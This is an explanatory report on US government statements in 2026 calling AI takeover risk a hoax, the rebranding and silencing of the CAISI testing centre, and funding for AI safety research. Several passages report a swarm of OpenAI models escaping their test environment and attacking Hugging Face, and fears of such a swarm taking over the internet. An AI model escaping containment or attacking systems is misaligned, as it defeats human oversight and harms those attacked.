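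Sequent's founders call the big developers' approach "essentially reactive" because it fixes faults without explaining when the fixes will fail. They want principled reasons to expect that systems that behave well in tests will also do so in situations nobody can control. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within a couple of years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, but funders who believe that alignment is nearly solved may be reluctant to pay. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, partly because its independence would let it raise the alarm about companies like his own.

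## Government statements that AI risks are unfounded

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He cited no study or inquiry. The US government's centre for testing AI models had already lost its director and stopped publishing its results, so the president's posts cannot have caused either change. Any effect of the posts on research will come later and will be hard to separate from the effects of other events that autumn.

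### What Trump and Sacks said

The posts followed a week of public warnings that began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He was worried about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind the United States.

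Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

Trump responded with six posts in one day. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he compared the fear of AI with the investigation of his links to Russia and with "the Global Warming Scam", and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson,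 backed him. That day Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who had been the White House's "AI czar", offered a fuller explanation, his theory of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

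Part of this account is true, since wealthy donors openly fund AI safety organisations. But an organised, well-funded campaign can still be right about the danger.

### What kind of statements these were

Trump's answer on 10 September was a personal opinion. His posts four days later come closer to a closure statement, because he told the public there was nothing to fear and, as president, has authority over the agencies that fund research. The posts began as a "fear is unfounded" statement about AI taking over the world, but the words "all other things bad" broadened it almost to a claim that AI is safe.

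Expert committees that dismiss a fear normally publish their reasons so that readers can look for flaws. The committees on leaded petrol and the MMR vaccine did this. Trump gave readers nothing to check and did not say what finding would change his mind.

Trump's posts were also inconsistent. They called AI risks a hoax, but they also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (quoted in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026), which implies that at least some of the risk was real.

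Sacks's September remarks were not official statements, because he had left his post by August, when Fortune (2026) called him a former czar. He still held the post in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

### The case for dismissing the fear

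On 21 September, Trump attacked the record of people warning about AI, saying they were the same people who had said "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

A better version of this argument would cite past warnings about AI itself. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding little sign of misuse. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. The argument would conclude that people who have raised false alarms deserve less trust the next time.

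How much the lack of a catastrophe so far should count against people who warned of one depends on what they predicted. If one theory puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at zero, ten years without a catastrophe are certain under the second theory but still have a 90 per cent chance under the first. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should still give the first a probability of about 47 per cent. The record counts heavily only against people who predicted disaster by a date that has passed. It counts for even less if the danger grows as the systems become more powerful, because the years so far would then have been the safest. Some warnings have also come true. The models that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from the secure environment in which OpenAI was testing them.

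Trump's comparison with climate change weakens his case. The evidence that humans are warming the planet is very strong, so people who warned about it have a good record on that subject.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about motives. Established companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and all the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Anthropic could therefore sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from the regulation. This is a good reason to examine the details of any rule that a large AI company proposes.

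Trump drew the opposite conclusion about who would profit. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would ruin these companies, their leaders are arguing against their own interests, which usually makes people more believable. Sacks's version avoids this problem, but neither directly addresses whether AI is dangerous. Huang, who agreed with Trump on the telephone that there was too much alarm, sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer of them if they slowed down.

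A more serious argument is that delay could do harm. If the United States slows down and China does not, China may still build the dangerous systems, under a government that Americans cannot supervise. Suppose a one-year American pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by American systems from 5 to 4 per cent, but raise the chance of one caused by Chinese systems from 1 to 3 per cent. The pause would then raise the total chance from about 6 to about 7 per cent. It would also postpone any benefits of the technology in medicine and elsewhere.

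Altman partly accepted this. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but he also asked the government to help arrange a slowdown among several countries.

The administration's best argument is that pausing unilaterally would give up the lead. This argument works only if the danger is real enough for a pause to be worth considering, so it does not support the claim that the fear is a hoax. Someone who accepts it has more reason to fund safety research, which might reduce the danger without giving up the lead.

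### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight. In February, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security rather than bias and freedom of speech.

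The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In March 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that NIST had sent its outside research partners a revised agreement. In it, NIST omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

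The revised agreement, like the lists of flagged words at other federal agencies that year, showed researchers which subjects had gone out of favour, but it did not declare any risk resolved.

But CAISI continued much the same work under its new name. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, the first of which reported security weaknesses. NIST also issued guidance on the statistics of testing language models. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. A researcher who searched only for the phrase "AI safety" would have overestimated the decline.

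### Cancelled grants at the National Science Foundation

In April and May 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled many research grants. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained records in which Zachary Terrell, who worked with the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote on 19 May that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated". FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) quotes the message. The government blacked out the list before releasing the records.

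In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told Congress that the White House was not involved in deciding which proposals got NSF funding. After the records came out, a White House spokesperson said that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

Terrell's message concerned misinformation, and the released records do not identify any cancelled grant for AI safety. But they show that the White House can select grants by subject and have the agency end them. If officials treated AI safety the same way, researchers would lose their grants whether or not they believed the president.

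### The testing centre in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the government announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the government's earlier approach. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

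On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, describes cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced systems. Companies could volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for a classified process to measure how well models can hack.

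A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. The reported reason, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Three months later, the president called such risks a hoax.

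CAISI kept testing models, so the government still had a form of surveillance, but whatever the reason for the secrecy, outside researchers could not see the data or find mistakes in it. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. That is a weaker reason for withholding everything, since CAISI could publish its methods and general conclusions without the dangerous details.

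Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, he asked Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason, so his departure is not evidence of a protest. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

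### Who pays for AI safety research

CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Transformer reports that its British counterpart has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The developers' safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, although CAISI may have reported some privately.

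| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US government | About $15 million in 2026 | CAISI's whole budget |
| British government | Almost $90 million a year, by Transformer's comparison | The AI Security Institute's whole budget |
| British-led Alignment Project | More than £15 million, announced in July 2025 | Grants for alignment research |
| Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker | About $40 million, announced in February 2025 | Grants for technical AI safety research |

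These sums cannot simply be added together, because the two institutes' budgets cover testing and advice to government as well as research. The table also leaves out AI companies, which employ many of the field's researchers but do not routinely publish their safety spending.

One Open Philanthropy call for proposals was worth more than two and a half times CAISI's annual budget. Much AI safety research would continue even if the American government spent nothing on it. Researchers studying lead after 1926 had no such alternative to industry money.

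A private charity, however, cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model, and it has no access to classified test results. Relying on one large donor is also risky because the donor can stop paying, as the United States did with the World Health Organization's malaria account. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds research in this field and is also the main funder of Transformer, which publishes journalism about it.

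Before Trump's posts, some members of Congress wanted to spend more on CAISI. In late June a House committee considered a bill that would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A ceiling set by another committee prevented a larger increase. A separate draft bill would have authorised $100 million, but it lost most Democrats' support because it would also have overridden state laws.

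### What happened after the statements

By early November the government had renamed the testing centre again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research.

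Staff who report to the White House may hesitate to deliver findings that contradict the president, but reporting there could also give them more influence. Transformer complained in July that although CAISI tested models competently, nobody in government had to listen to it. Comparing test reports from before and after the change would show which effect was stronger, but CAISI no longer publishes them.

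The administration has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. In September it had reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Apart from the new reporting line, these developments continue what began in the spring and summer. The centre had no permanent head and had published no model reviews before 14 September, and this had not changed by November. No public information connects the new reporting line or the refused documents to the president's posts.

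### Signs that the question stayed open

Parts of the administration had acted for months as if advanced AI were dangerous. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes a struggle for influence over these decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another official pushed for terms closer to Sacks's views. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, also describes contradictory impulses on regulation in its critical account, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Some of these officials may have cared more about security or trade than about losing control of AI, but they treated at least some of the alleged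 dangers as real.

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry begun that summer, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. The inquiry is about whether the companies treated consumers fairly, so it will not establish whether AI could escape human control, but it could reveal internal safety records.

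Trump soon took a different position in diplomacy. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Axios reported that the two governments would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though two months earlier he had written that the only guardrail necessary was a smart president. He gave no details of the joint guardrails, so the change may be mostly rhetorical.

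Other governments and international bodies never accepted the dismissal. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union called for global rules on AI in the week before the posts. On the day of the posts, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries and companies to act, and a diplomat said the Security Council would meet to discuss AI the following week. In November, according to Al Jazeera, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. These are mostly calls for rules, not research, but a scientist in London or Brussels who wants to study loss of control has little reason to think that officials consider the question settled.

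Researchers may also find a president's unsupported claim easier to ignore than a mistaken report by respected experts. A toxicologist who read in 1926 that a committee of professors had found no good grounds for a ban might reasonably have moved to another subject, but an AI researcher learns almost nothing about AI from a post that compares the fear of it to an impeachment. If the September statements reduce research, they will probably do so by limiting funding and access to models, and only slightly by changing what scientists believe.

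### Why three months is too short

By early December 2026, fewer than twelve weeks had passed since the posts. The NSF aims to decide on most proposals within six months, so a researcher who applied the day after the posts might still be waiting for an answer. Most papers published in those weeks came from projects begun months or years earlier. A count of grants or publications would therefore mostly reflect decisions researchers and funders made before the president posted.

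Direct evidence of interference could take even longer to appear. Terrell's May 2025 message became public about 17 months after he wrote it, and only because an outside group requested the records. At that pace, a similar message written in September 2026 would become public in early 2028.

Any comparison is difficult because the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay also gave people new reasons to study AI risk that summer and autumn. If applications for such research rise in 2027, the statements may still have kept them from rising further. Comparing American researchers who depend on federal money with those who do not would help, because both groups heard the same warnings. A similar comparison helped with the economists who avoided flagged words. But for AI research, it would miss work inside the AI companies and the government's classified tests, where much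 of the evidence about the most capable models now is.
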